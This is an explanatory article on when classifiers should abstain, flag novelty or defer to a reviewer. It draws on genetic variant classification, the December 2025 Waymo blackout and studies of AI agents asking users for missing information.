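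The guarantee is weaker than it may sound for anyone who mainly wants to catch novel inputs, because it limits how often the system wrongly leaves out the joker as a share of all inputs, not of novel ones. If the limit is 2% and only 1% of inputs are novel, the system can miss every novel input and still stay within the limit. This happened in one of Xie and colleagues' simulations, where new categories were so rare that the method never used the joker.

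The test also assumes that new categories keep appearing at the same rate as in the existing data. This suits collections that grow by themselves, such as faces or species records. But in a classifier built from thousands of pictures each of cats, dogs and horses, no category has only one example, so the p-value is 1/(n + 1) for every input. The test would therefore treat an airplane as a member of a known category.

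### Who gets an answer

A threshold that lowers the error rate on average can raise it for some people. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text in which networks were known to rely on a misleading clue. In one, networks had to find fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Many patients with this condition already have a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube and miss the condition in untreated patients.

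Abstaining more often raised average accuracy on all five datasets, but its effect on the group with the lowest accuracy varied. On CelebA, where the task was recognizing hair colour, accuracy for that group fell as the threshold rose. On three others, including the X-rays, it sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell. On MultiNLI, where the task was determining whether one sentence follows from another, every group improved, but unequally. When the network answered half of the inputs instead of all of them, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the second worst.

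The cause is that the network makes some errors with high confidence. Suppose it examines ten patients with fluid but no tube. It gets six right with about 70% confidence and wrongly clears the other four with 95% confidence. A threshold of 90% removes the six correct answers and keeps the four errors, so accuracy for this group falls from 60% to zero. Jones and colleagues found that the worst groups had disproportionately many confident errors. They also compared each system with a hypothetical one that kept the same number of right answers and the same number of wrong answers, but chose them at random, regardless of group, from all the answers the network would have given without abstaining. The worst group's accuracy was substantially higher in the hypothetical system.

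*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that a system that abstains when uncertain may withhold its help most often from groups with little training data, where uncertainty tends to be concentrated. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) raises a similar objection about small subgroups and proposes abstaining only where the data provide enough evidence to rule out either possible answer.

The effect isn't universal. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examines systems that predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. With the threshold set to abstain on 20% of predictions, the abstention rate was between 19% and 22% for every gender category. It varied more with age, from 15–18% for the younger year groups to 22–29% for the older ones. These rates don't show whether the remaining predictions were equally accurate for each group.

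Jones and colleagues reduced the disparities by training networks to be about equally accurate for every group before any abstention. Abstaining then improved accuracy for each group, but the training requires knowing which group each example belongs to. Calibrating the threshold doesn't remove the disparities by itself, because a bound on selective risk covers only the average. For example, if the overall error rate is 1% and all the errors fall in a group that receives 5% of the answers, that group's error rate is 20%. Developers can calibrate a separate threshold for each group, but each threshold needs its own labelled examples. Certifying a 1% error rate with 95% confidence takes at least 299 answered examples from the group.

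## How genetic laboratories classify variants they cannot yet interpret

Genetic laboratories can report a variant as being of uncertain significance (VUS) when they can't tell whether it is harmful, and the limits of this class are set as probabilities that the variant causes disease. Human DNA has about three billion chemical letters, and each person's sequence differs from a standard reference in millions of places. Nearly all of these differences, called variants, are harmless. Testing concentrates on genes, the stretches of DNA with instructions for building proteins. A missense variant changes one letter of a gene so that the protein gets a different amino acid (one of its building blocks) at one position. The protein may then work normally, poorly or not at all, and laboratories often can't tell which from the sequence alone.

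Many laboratories follow guidelines that the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) issued in 2015 together with the Association for Molecular Pathology. The guidelines sort variants into five classes: benign, likely benign, variant of uncertain significance (VUS), likely pathogenic and pathogenic. A class expresses how sure the laboratory is that the variant causes a disease, not how serious the disease is. "Likely" means at least 90% sure. The VUS class covers everything in between. *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance* (Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2026) puts the probability that a VUS causes disease at 10% to 90%.

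VUSs are very common. Chen, Facio and colleagues (2023), in *Rates and Classification of Variants of Uncertain Significance*, examined the results of 1,689,845 people whom one company had tested for inherited disorders. Of these people, 41% had at least one VUS, and 32% had only VUSs. Most of the variants were missense changes. Rarity is a large part of why variants are hard to interpret. ClinVar, a public database, holds more than four million different variants. According to Mighton and colleagues, 78% of them were submitted by only one laboratory, which suggests that most have turned up in only one person.

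### The evidence

A variant that causes a rare and severe childhood disease can't be common in the general population. Laboratories therefore look up an uninterpreted variant in gnomAD, a database of DNA sequences from hundreds of thousands of people. A high frequency is good evidence that the variant is benign. Absence from the database is only weak evidence that it is pathogenic, because many harmless variants are also rare.

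Computer programs predict whether a change is likely to damage the protein, and experiments test this directly. *Insights on improving accessibility and usability of functional data* describes a newer type of experiment that tests nearly every possible variant of a sequence in parallel.

Other evidence comes from patients and their families. A variant is more suspicious if the patient's symptoms point to that one gene, or if relatives who have the disease also have the variant. A variant that appears in an affected child but in neither parent (a de novo variant) can be especially informative. In Chen and colleagues' data, laboratory staff had used de novo evidence over 1,000 times more often, and experimental studies 12 times more often, for VUSs that they later upgraded than for those that remained VUSs.

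### From points to probabilities

The 2015 guidelines rate each piece of evidence as supporting, moderate, strong or very strong, and list the combinations that are enough for each class. A later system assigns points to each piece of evidence and adds them up instead. *Evaluating predictors of kinase activity of STK11 variants* gives the values as 1, 2, 4 and 8 points, which are negative if the evidence favours a benign classification.

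The points are logarithms. The system assumes that, before anyone looks at the evidence, a variant has a 10% probability of being pathogenic, which is odds of 1 to 9. Very strong evidence multiplies the odds by 350, the value used in *A machine learning approach based on ACMG/AMP guidelines for genomic variant classification*. Since very strong evidence is worth eight points, one point multiplies the odds by the eighth root of 350, about 2.08. Moderate evidence multiplies them by 4.3 and strong evidence by 18.7. For a variant with a given total:

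odds = (1/9) × 2.08^points

probability = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

At 3 points, for example, the odds are 9.0 ÷ 9, or 1 to 1, so the probability is 50%. The class limits below are those in *Assessing Allele Frequency Information* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

| Total points | Probability of being pathogenic | Class |
|---|---|---|
| −7 or less | under 0.1% | Benign |
| −6 to −1 | 0.1% to 5% | Likely benign |
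| 0 | 10% | VUS |
| 1 | 19% | VUS |
| 2 | 32% | VUS |
| 3 | 50% | VUS |
| 4 | 68% | VUS |
| 5 | 81% | VUS |
| 6 to 9 | 90% to 99% | Likely pathogenic |
| 10 or more | over 99% | Pathogenic |

A variant with no evidence either way starts at the bottom of the range for variants of uncertain significance (VUS). One piece of supporting-level evidence that it is benign moves it to "likely benign", while "likely pathogenic" takes six points of evidence that it is pathogenic. The requirements differ because the variant starts with only a 10% probability of being pathogenic. Under Chow's rule, limits of 10% and 90% would suit a laboratory if a wrong answer in either direction is ten times as bad as no answer.

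Adding points is equivalent to multiplying odds, which is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the variant's true class. Two prediction programs trained on the same data are not independent, so counting both would overstate the evidence. *OtoVCE*, a 2026 system for classifying variants linked to hearing loss, assumes independence but notes that the guidelines cap the total weight of computational evidence, which limits the resulting error.

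The 10% starting probability also depends on who is being tested. *CAGI, the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, establishes progress and prospects* attributes the figure to experience with the BRCA genes, which are linked to breast and ovarian cancer. It adds that up to 25% of rare variants are pathogenic in some single-gene disorders, while at most about 1.5% of missense variants in an apparently healthy person could cause disease. For a starting probability of 1%, the CAGI researchers raised the odds required for very strong evidence from about 350 to 8,511. Each point must then multiply the odds by 3.1 instead of 2.08, so the same experiment or family study is worth fewer points when the person tested is healthy.

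### Classifying an invented variant

Suppose a laboratory finds an unfamiliar missense variant in TP53, a gene whose pathogenic variants greatly increase the risk of cancer, sometimes from infancy. The variant is absent from gnomAD (1 point), a prediction program rates it as damaging (1 point), and experiments show that the altered protein works only partly (2 points). The total of 4 points corresponds to a 68% probability that the variant is pathogenic, so the laboratory classifies it as a variant of uncertain significance (VUS).

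The laboratory then tests the patient's relatives. *A quantitative, Bayesian-informed approach to gene-specific variant classification* (Fortuno, Frone and colleagues, 2025) sets out how many points this evidence earns for a TP53 variant. The laboratory counts the meioses, here meaning each passing of DNA from parent to child, that link relatives who have both the variant and a relevant cancer. Three or four meioses earn 1 point, five or six earn 2, and seven or more, across more than one family, earn 4. If the laboratory finds five, the total rises to 6 points and the probability that the variant is pathogenic rises to 90%, so it is reclassified as likely pathogenic. If it finds only four, the total is 5 and the variant remains a VUS.

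A parent passes on a given variant half the time, so an irrelevant variant would be inherited along with the disease through five parent-to-child transmissions by chance in only one of 32 families. The rules are more cautious and multiply the odds that the variant causes the disease by only 4.3. A family study also can't distinguish the variant's effect from that of an undetected variant nearby, because the two are nearly always inherited together.

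If the relatives with cancer had lacked the variant, the general guidelines would have counted this as strong evidence that the variant is benign, worth −4 points. The total would then have been 0.

A variant can also change class because the rules change. Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessment of variants of uncertain significance in tumor suppressor genes*, describe a man with skin tumours called leiomyomas and a history of kidney cancer, which together point almost exclusively to the gene FH. His FH variant had 4 points, one each for its rarity, a computer prediction, the family pattern and his symptoms. Newer guidance from the Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen), a US-funded programme that refines the rules, allows 5 points for symptoms this specific. It also removes the family point, because when only one gene can cause a disease, a harmless variant next to the real cause would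 be inherited along with the disease too. The new total was 7, which made the variant likely pathogenic.

Kim and colleagues applied the same guidance to 101 VUSs in seven genes, and 31 became likely pathogenic. The share ranged from none in TSC1 to eight of nine in STK11. These figures show the effect of the new guidance, not whether the new classifications are correct.

### No evidence and conflicting evidence

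A variant that nobody has studied has 0 points, and so does the TP53 variant after the unfavourable family study, because its 4 points on each side cancel out. The system gives both variants a probability of 10% and the same class, but they need different follow-up. Almost any new evidence will help with the unstudied variant, whereas for the TP53 variant someone should first check whether one of the existing results is wrong, for instance because a relative's cancer had an unrelated cause or because the experiment measured the wrong function of the protein.

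A single total shows the balance of the evidence but not the amount. A laboratory can record both by adding up the evidence for pathogenic and the evidence for benign separately, as the company in Chen and colleagues' study did. A variant with no evidence on either side then looks different from one with a lot on both.

### What happened to 151,368 variants

Many laboratories divide VUSs into three subclasses. VUS-high variants lean towards pathogenic but lack the evidence to be called likely pathogenic, VUS-low variants lean towards benign, and VUS-mid variants lie between. Bennett, Karbassi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct rates of VUS reclassification are observed when subclassifying VUS*, tested whether these subclasses predict later reclassification. They combined the records of four US laboratories, Baylor Genetics, Labcorp, Quest Diagnostics and the Laboratory for Molecular Medicine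 at Mass General Brigham, each of which had used subclasses for at least ten years. The laboratories had written their own rules for assigning subclasses, but all four placed both variants with no evidence and variants with evenly balanced evidence in VUS-mid.

The researchers compared the first and latest classifications of 151,368 variants within each laboratory's study period. These periods differed but all fell between January 2016 and February 2024. About 5,000 variants, or 3.3%, had changed class or subclass. Changes towards benign were 4.3 times more common than changes towards pathogenic.

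Among VUS-low variants that were reclassified, nine were downgraded for every one upgraded. The ratio was 6 to 1 for VUS-mid and 1.4 to 1 for VUS-high. No VUS-low variant became likely pathogenic or pathogenic, and only five rose to VUS-high. VUS-high variants changed most often (519 moves, 10.2%), though not at every laboratory.

Nearly all the downward moves from VUS-high ended in a lower VUS subclass, so the 1.4 to 1 ratio does not show that most VUS-high variants are harmless. Only two fell as far as likely benign, and none became benign. Every upward move from VUS-high led out of the VUS class, and the ratio implies a little over 200 of these. This comparison is itself tilted towards pathogenic, because a variant with 5 points needs only one more to become likely pathogenic but has to lose six to become likely benign. Distance from the threshold also helps explain the VUS-low result,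 since a variant near 0 points would need a great deal of new evidence to reach 6.

The study's main limit is that the laboratories assessed most variants only once, so "unchanged" usually means that nobody looked again. Labcorp and Quest had kept full histories, and among variants assessed at least twice, 12% changed at Labcorp and 25% at Quest. Those variants are not a random sample, because a laboratory often reassesses a variant only after finding it in another patient. The finding about VUS-low is thus strong evidence that such upgrades are rare, but it doesn't show that all VUS-low variants are harmless.

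Other studies also find that most reclassified VUSs move towards benign. Chen and colleagues found that 7.3% of VUSs changed class and that 80% of those moved to benign or likely benign. These downgrades took 31 months on average, while upgrades took 22. Mighton and colleagues report that 75% to 95% of reclassified VUSs move towards benign, depending on the study. We would expect this from a starting probability of 10%, since most variants that enter the class are benign.

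### The draft version 4.0 standard

ACMG, the Association for Molecular Pathology, the College of American Pathologists and ClinGen are preparing version 4.0 of the guidelines to succeed the 2015 version. ACMG (2025) announced that the new version will keep the five classes, add a points-based framework, and give the three VUS subclasses standard names and limits. ELLA's *Adapt to ACMG Sequence Variant Classification (SVC) 4.0*, a planning note by the developers of variant-interpretation software, gives the limits in an early draft as 0 to 1 points for VUS-low, 2 to 3 for VUS-mid and 4 to 5 for VUS-high. In that draft, "benign" begins at −4 instead of −7.

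In that draft, absence from population databases adds no points by itself. If everything else stayed the same, the hypothetical TP53 variant would have 3 points before the favourable family study and 5 after it, so it would still be a VUS.

The draft also moves variants with no evidence, or with evenly balanced evidence, from VUS-mid to VUS-low, because their total is 0. Bennett and colleagues expect that many variants the four laboratories called VUS-low would become likely benign under the draft. Their finding that no VUS-low variant rose to likely pathogenic may therefore not hold for the new VUS-low category.

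In *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues report a trial of the draft standards in which about 26 participants classified each of 30 variants. When they merged the results into three groups (pathogenic or likely pathogenic, variant of uncertain significance (VUS), and benign or likely benign), agreement exceeded 90% for 28 of the variants. When they counted the three VUS subclasses separately, agreement fell below 80% for four variants, three of them large deletions. The organizers supplied the evidence, so the trial tested whether participants applied the rules consistently but not whether they would find the same evidence.

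One test variant had conflicting data that added up to 0 points, and 25 of 26 participants classified it as VUS-low. But people can agree on a class and still doubt it, and 42% of participants disagreed with the draft's classification of two variants as likely benign. Each of those classifications rested on a single negative point, one from population data and the other from a computer prediction.

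The draft also limits how much related evidence can add to a variant's score. ClinGen's *ACMGv4 Variant Pathogenicity Profile*, which is also unfinished, adds up scores within groups of evidence, such as observations of patients, and caps each group's total. In its worked example, observations of people affected by a variant that causes hearing loss are worth 5.5 points, but only 5 count toward the variant's final score of 16.

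The standard was still a draft in the summer of 2026. The pilot's third phase began on July 14, according to ClinGen's *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* (2026), and ClinGen warns users that the calculator is not intended for clinical use.

### Why some groups receive more uncertain results

People of non-European ancestry receive VUS results more often. Chen and colleagues found one VUS for every 46 genes tested in Pacific Islander people, compared with one for every 71 in Ashkenazi Jewish people. White people had a lower rate than every other group except Ashkenazi Jewish and Hispanic people.

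These categories came from clinicians' forms, and self-reported categories can hide differences. In *Ancestry-informative markers and variants of uncertain significance on hereditary cancer panels*, Farooqi, Ricker and colleagues (2026) estimated the ancestry of 597 cancer patients from their DNA. After they adjusted for the laboratory, the year and the number of genes tested, the odds of having a VUS were 2.06 times as high for patients of mainly East Asian ancestry as for those of mainly European ancestry, and 1.92 times as high for those of mainly Middle Eastern ancestry. The estimate for African ancestry was 2.48, but it was based on only 22 patients and could have been due to chance.

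The reference data explain much of this. A variant that is common in one population can look rare if the database contains few people from that population. *Equity in genome sequencing for rare disease diagnosis* (Tallman, Moutsianas and colleagues, 2026) studied 29,405 patients in the UK's 100,000 Genomes Project, where software selects variants for scientists to review. Patients of East African ancestry had 2.77 times as many variants selected as comparable patients of European ancestry. Only 3.4% of the East African group's selected variants led to a diagnosis, compared with 9.3% for all patients.

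One of these variants, in the gene CHAMP1, came from a patient with intellectual disability. It was absent from the version of gnomAD that the software used. In a separate UK collection that included 114 people of East African ancestry, 2.2% of that group's copies of the gene carried the variant. That is far too common for the cause of a rare and severe disorder that usually arises de novo.

Tallman and colleagues then filtered the selected variants again, using frequencies from this UK collection. The new filter removed 24% of the East African group's variants, including 13 of its 44 recorded VUSs, but none that had led to a diagnosis. A newer version of gnomAD, with over 800,000 people but no separate East African group, removed far fewer of the group's variants. For this purpose, 114 people from the matching population were more useful than several hundred thousand from others. The share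 of patients who received a diagnosis did not differ significantly by ancestry, so the main measured disadvantage was extra review and more uncertain results.

If missing reference data cause the extra VUSs, most should turn out to be benign. *Reclassification of variants of uncertain significance by race, ethnicity, and ancestry* (Pleasant, Boggan and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,032 VUSs in genes linked to breast cancer. Of the variants that laboratories reclassified, 92% moved toward benign. Laboratories reclassified 19% of the VUSs in White patients, 23% in Black patients and 27% in Asian patients. These differences were not statistically significant, but the Asian group had only 56 VUSs, so the study could have missed a real difference.

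### How AI predictions count as evidence

AlphaMissense, an AI model that Google DeepMind released in 2023, scores missense variants from 0 to 1 by how likely they are to be damaging and labels those in a middle band "ambiguous". Laboratories set similar bands for other predictors. Kim and colleagues counted a score of 0.7 or more from the program REVEL as evidence that a variant is pathogenic, a score below 0.2 as evidence that it is benign, and scores in between as evidence for neither.

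To turn a score into points, researchers take variants whose class is already known and calculate a likelihood ratio for each range of scores:

likelihood ratio = share of pathogenic variants in the range ÷ share of benign variants in the range

The number of points is the logarithm of this ratio to base 2.08, the conversion that *The PS4-likelihood ratio calculator* describes for another type of evidence. If 30% of pathogenic variants and 5% of benign ones score between 0.8 and 0.9, the ratio is 6, so a score in that range earns 2.4 points and counts as moderate evidence. If 12% of each group score between 0.4 and 0.5, the ratio is 1 and a score in that range earns no points. Scores are indeterminate if their ratio lies between about 0.48 and 2.08, which is too close to 1 to earn a point in either direction.

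A prediction normally decides a variant's class only when the other evidence has brought the variant close to the boundary between classes. *Comprehensive evaluation of AlphaMissense predictions by evidence quantification* examines the effect of adding AlphaMissense to 1,141 VUSs that had no computational evidence. A prediction at supporting strength can move a variant up out of the VUS class only if the variant already has 5 points, and down out of it only if the variant has 0. An indeterminate prediction adds 0 points, the same as having no prediction.

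The conversion also depends on the gene. *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* cites an estimate that 4.41% of rare missense variants in disease genes are pathogenic, but the share in an individual gene can be much higher or lower. A conversion based on the average can therefore give a prediction too much weight in one gene and too little in another. *An integrated, scaled approach to resolve TSC2 variants of uncertain significance* instead uses AlphaMissense thresholds calibrated for TSC2 alone and combines them with experimental results worth between −2 and 4 points. Calibrating for one gene requires enough variants of known class in that gene, and many genes have few.

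Newer systems also use language models. *OtoVCE* first applies fixed rules and calls its language model only if the resulting probability lies between 10% and 99%. The model's assessment then becomes further evidence in the same calculation.

An indeterminate score means that pathogenic and benign variants get such scores about equally often, not that the variant is unlike those the predictor learned from. A variant in a poorly studied gene can receive an extreme score, just as the airplane received 94% for "cat", and calibration based on other genes doesn't prevent this.

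### What carries over to AI classifiers

Developers of AI classifiers could adopt several of these practices. A laboratory records each piece of evidence separately, so staff can see why a variant is a VUS and which result would settle it. A classifier that reports only "confidence 68%" doesn't give its users this information. The four-laboratory study also shows the value of following up cases that a system left unclassified. For example, an archive could record what its unlabelled photographs turned out to show, then check whether its "probably a cat" group contained more cats than its "probably not a cat" group. The East African results suggest checking whose inputs a system most often treats as unfamiliar, because the reference collection may be at fault.

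The points system assumes every variant is either pathogenic or benign for the disease in question. Its formula assigns a probability to "pathogenic" and the rest to "benign", just as a softmax classifier for cats, dogs and horses divides all its probability among those three classes. No points total can therefore show that neither class fits, even when the total is low or the evidence conflicts.

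Some variants fit neither class. Bennett and colleagues found four that laboratories had first called benign, likely benign or VUS-low and later reclassified as risk alleles. A risk allele slightly raises the risk of a common disease but does not cause it alone. One of the four had been a VUS-low for MODY, a form of diabetes caused by a single gene, and became a likely risk allele for type 2 diabetes. More evidence about MODY would only have moved its classification closer to benign. Classifying it correctly required considering a different disease and a category outside the five classes.

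Each classification concerns one variant and one named disease, and it assumes that the gene can cause that disease. Researchers have not yet established that link for many genes. If a patient has an undescribed disease, a laboratory could correctly classify every variant it examined and still fail to explain the illness.

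## Choosing between abstaining, flagging novelty and deferring

Chow's rule compares answering with abstaining. A system that can pass an input to a reviewer has a further option, and its cost depends on how often the reviewer is wrong:

expected cost of deferring = cost of a review + chance that the reviewer is wrong × cost of an error

*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the cost of deferral in the same way, as a fixed penalty for consulting the expert plus a weight times the expert's error.

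Suppose a system reads hospital scans, and an error has a loss of 100, abstaining has a loss of 10 because the patient has to come back for another test, and a review by a radiologist has a loss of 4. If the radiologist errs on 5% of such cases, deferring has an expected loss of 4 + 0.05 × 100 = 9, slightly less than abstaining. If the case is also new to the radiologist and the error rate is 30%, deferring has an expected loss of 34, so the system should abstain.

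| Scan | Answer | Abstain | Defer | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear case of a listed disease (system wrong 2% of the time) | 2 | 10 | 9 | Answer |
| Ambiguous between two listed diseases (system wrong 45% of the time) | 45 | 10 | 9 | Defer |
| Unlisted disease that the radiologist knows | 100 | 10 | 9 | Defer |
| Unlisted disease that is new to the radiologist too | 100 | 10 | 34 | Abstain |

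Both unlisted diseases are new to the system. A novelty score doesn't distinguish them, because it measures how unfamiliar a scan is to the system, not to the radiologist. If r is the probability that the case is new to the radiologist, the expected loss from deferring is 9 + 25r, which is more than the expected loss from abstaining once r exceeds 4%.

This comparison assumes that the radiologist always gives an answer. A radiologist who recognized every case beyond their knowledge would abstain on the 30% of cases they would otherwise get wrong, and deferring would cost only 4 + 0.30 × 10 = 7. Few people judge their own limits that well, and with these costs deferring is worthwhile only if the radiologist withholds at least about nine in ten of their wrong answers. If the radiologist's answer form offers only the system's own list of diseases, every possible answer to a novel input is wrong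 and deferring costs 104.

The system can add a novelty flag to any of these responses. The flag changes nothing for the current patient, so it is worthwhile only if the record helps with later cases. Suppose that recording and following up a flag counts as a loss of 1, and that each genuine flag prevents a loss of 10 later because staff learn to recognize the disease. If a quarter of flags are genuine, as in the earlier example where 2% of inputs were novel, the average flag prevents a loss of 2.5, so flagging is worthwhile. If only 3% are genuine, the average flag prevents a loss of 0.3, which is too little to justify flagging.

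### Learning to defer

A single error rate doesn't capture how a reviewer's accuracy varies by type of case. A radiologist, for example, may be excellent at fractures and poor at rare tumours. Learning to defer trains a system to predict, for each input, whether the reviewer will do better than the system itself. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras et al., 2017) introduced this approach and compared it with rejection learning, where the system passes on whatever it is unsure about, regardless of who will receive it. Learning to defer gave higher accuracy at each deferral rate because the model had adapted to the reviewer's strengths and weaknesses.

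Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that when all errors cost the same and a review is free, the best rule is:

defer if P(expert is right | x) ≥ highest P(category k | x)

Here x is the input. If a review carries a penalty, the system subtracts it from the left side. In the hospital example, the penalty for a review is 4% of the penalty for an error, so the system treats a radiologist who is right 95% of the time as if they were right 91% of the time.

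To train such a system, developers need examples that include the input, the correct label and the expert's answer. They add one output to the network, "defer", next to the outputs for the known categories. For each example, training minimizes:

loss = −ln s(correct category) − [expert was right] × ln s(defer)

The function s is softmax over all the outputs, including "defer", and the bracket is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not. Each correct answer by the expert therefore raises the "defer" output for similar inputs. When the expert was wrong, only the first term remains, so the network learns the label as usual.

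With enough data and a flexible enough network, the outputs settle at values that reproduce the rule. If e is the probability that the expert is right, the output for "defer" is e ÷ (1 + e), and the output for each category is its own probability divided by 1 + e. Suppose a scan has a 70% chance of showing pneumonia and a 30% chance of showing nothing, and the expert is right 95% of the time. The outputs are then 36% for pneumonia, 15% for nothing and 49% for "defer", which is the highest, so the system defers.

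Training the classifier and the deferral rule together also lets the classifier specialize. Mozannar and Sontag describe a population with two groups, where the expert classifies the larger group perfectly and a linear classifier could handle only the smaller one. A classifier trained by itself is fitted to both groups and probably fits neither. If it is trained with the deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit only the smaller one.

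### When nobody has measured the expert on novel inputs

The proof assumes that the training examples come from the same distribution as the inputs the system will later receive. If the examples contain no novel inputs, they contain no record of how the expert handles them, so the system has to guess whether to defer on a novel input based on the known inputs it resembles.

A network that can defer to experts might mistake an airplane for a cat. If the experts in its training data were worse than the network at recognizing cats, it has learned to label cat-like inputs itself, so it will label the airplane "cat". If the experts were better, it will defer the airplane, but only because of their skill with cats. Developers can get some evidence in advance of how well reviewers handle unknown categories by leaving a few categories out of the system's list and testing reviewers on them.

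Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, tested how deferral methods perform when familiar medical images change in appearance. Their retrospective study used 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. They compared two methods that learn when to defer with five that defer when a measure of the network's uncertainty passes a threshold. If a method defers the right images, accuracy on the rest should rise as it defers more.

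On ordinary test images, both learned methods did this at first, but one began to fail at a deferral rate of about 15% and the other at about 40%. One of them had learned a shortcut and deferred mostly images with glaucoma, whether or not it could classify them. When the researchers added visual noise, this method consistently deferred images it would have classified correctly and kept those it got wrong. The best uncertainty-based method, SWAG, continued to work on noisy images. It measures how much the prediction varies across slightly different versions of the network's weights. Monte Carlo dropout, another of the simpler methods, got worse as it deferred more, even on ordinary images.

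The study covers one disease and only two learned methods, and no doctor reviewed the deferred images. It also tested covariate shift, not new diseases. None of the networks classified glaucoma acceptably on photographs from a camera absent from the training data, so Wundram and Baumgartner did not test deferral on those photographs.

An expert's skill can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. In the hospital example, if a radiologist's error rate rises from 5% to 7%, the loss from deferring rises to 11, which is more than the loss from abstaining.

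Mou and colleagues built a system that decides whether to defer based partly on the time and the expert's recent accuracy. In a test on chest X-rays, it deferred less as a simulated radiologist tired over the week. Its average AUROC for detecting 14 medical findings was 0.84, compared with 0.79 for ordinary learning to defer. The team had exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to compare, so the gain in a real hospital might be smaller. In another test, they replayed the real answers of three people who had labelled everyday photographs. Accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, although the smallest gain could be due to chance.

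Once deployed, a system that defers to an expert gets data on the expert's accuracy only from the inputs it defers, and only if someone later checks the answers. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely defers can't detect when a tired expert has recovered. They suggest deferring occasionally just to collect this information. Occasionally sending novel inputs to a reviewer would also help, because otherwise the system will have no data on whether the reviewer can identify them.

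### Deferring to another model

The "expert" can be a larger or more specialized model. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) studies how to choose among several experts when each has its own cost for each input. A less accurate expert can be the best choice if it costs less to consult. If a second model costs 0.5 to run and errs on 8% of the ambiguous scans, deferring to it costs 8.5 in total, compared with 9 for the radiologist.

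This advantage disappears on a novel input if the second model has the same list of categories, because the second model will also be wrong, for a loss of 100.5. Two models that agree on "cat" may also look more convincing than one. A second model helps with novelty only if it knows more categories or can reject all the categories it knows.

Models also change when their providers update them, so error rates measured before an update may no longer hold. They may also be unavailable at times. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) describes a system that keeps learning how to defer as the available experts and their skill change.

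### When every car asks at once

So far we have not counted the time spent waiting for a review. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day but sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the person sends advice on the safest action but doesn't drive the car.

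Waymo (2026) later filed a timeline with the state regulator. Some signals had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level, and answers took longer. The cars were designed to wait for an answer, so some stood still at intersections. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they could not proceed without outside help. Waymo notes that some had other causes, such as heavy traffic. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that people had to retrieve stalled cars 62 times, and that by March 2026 Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide.

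*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the effect on the city's emergency services. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The city counted 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The city says its records can't fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut.

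The cars had a rule for dark traffic signals and usually followed it without help, so a dark signal was not a novel input. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked during smaller outages. The problem arose when one event made many cars uncertain at the same time.

Requests for help can quickly overwhelm human reviewers when many systems need it at once. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, each with a 1% chance of requesting help in any given minute, and 20 reviewers who can each answer one request a minute. An average of 10 requests arrive per minute, and if they are independent, the number exceeds 20 in fewer than one minute in 500. If a power cut raises every car's chance to 5%, the fleet initially makes 50 requests a minute and a queue forms. The queue stops growing when 600 cars are waiting, because the 400 still moving make only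 20 requests a minute, which the reviewers can handle. Each new request then waits about 30 minutes.

The requests became only five times as frequent, but the wait rose from almost nothing to half an hour. The same can happen when novel conditions affect many inputs at once, such as a new disease that reaches several hospitals in one week or a software update that changes the format of every file. A developer who plans staffing from the average number of deferrals on ordinary days will have too few reviewers when they are needed most.

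Waymo's remedies address the common cause of these requests. Staff now get an alert when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase, and they can mark a whole region as having a blackout. That single judgement applies to hundreds of cars, which then make fewer requests. A system can also include waiting time in the penalty for deferring. If each minute of waiting adds 0.5 to the penalty in the hospital example, deferring an ordinary case has a higher penalty than abstaining once the wait exceeds two minutes.

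### Agents that stop to ask

An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or an email account, to carry out a task in many steps. For an agent, deferring means stopping to ask the user. The timing matters because a wrong assumption affects everything the agent does afterwards.

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents office tasks that lacked an essential piece of information, along with a tool for asking the user. Each of three models from late 2025 completed 100 sessions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. When they asked, GPT-5.2 had already completed 43% of its actions on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed 50%.

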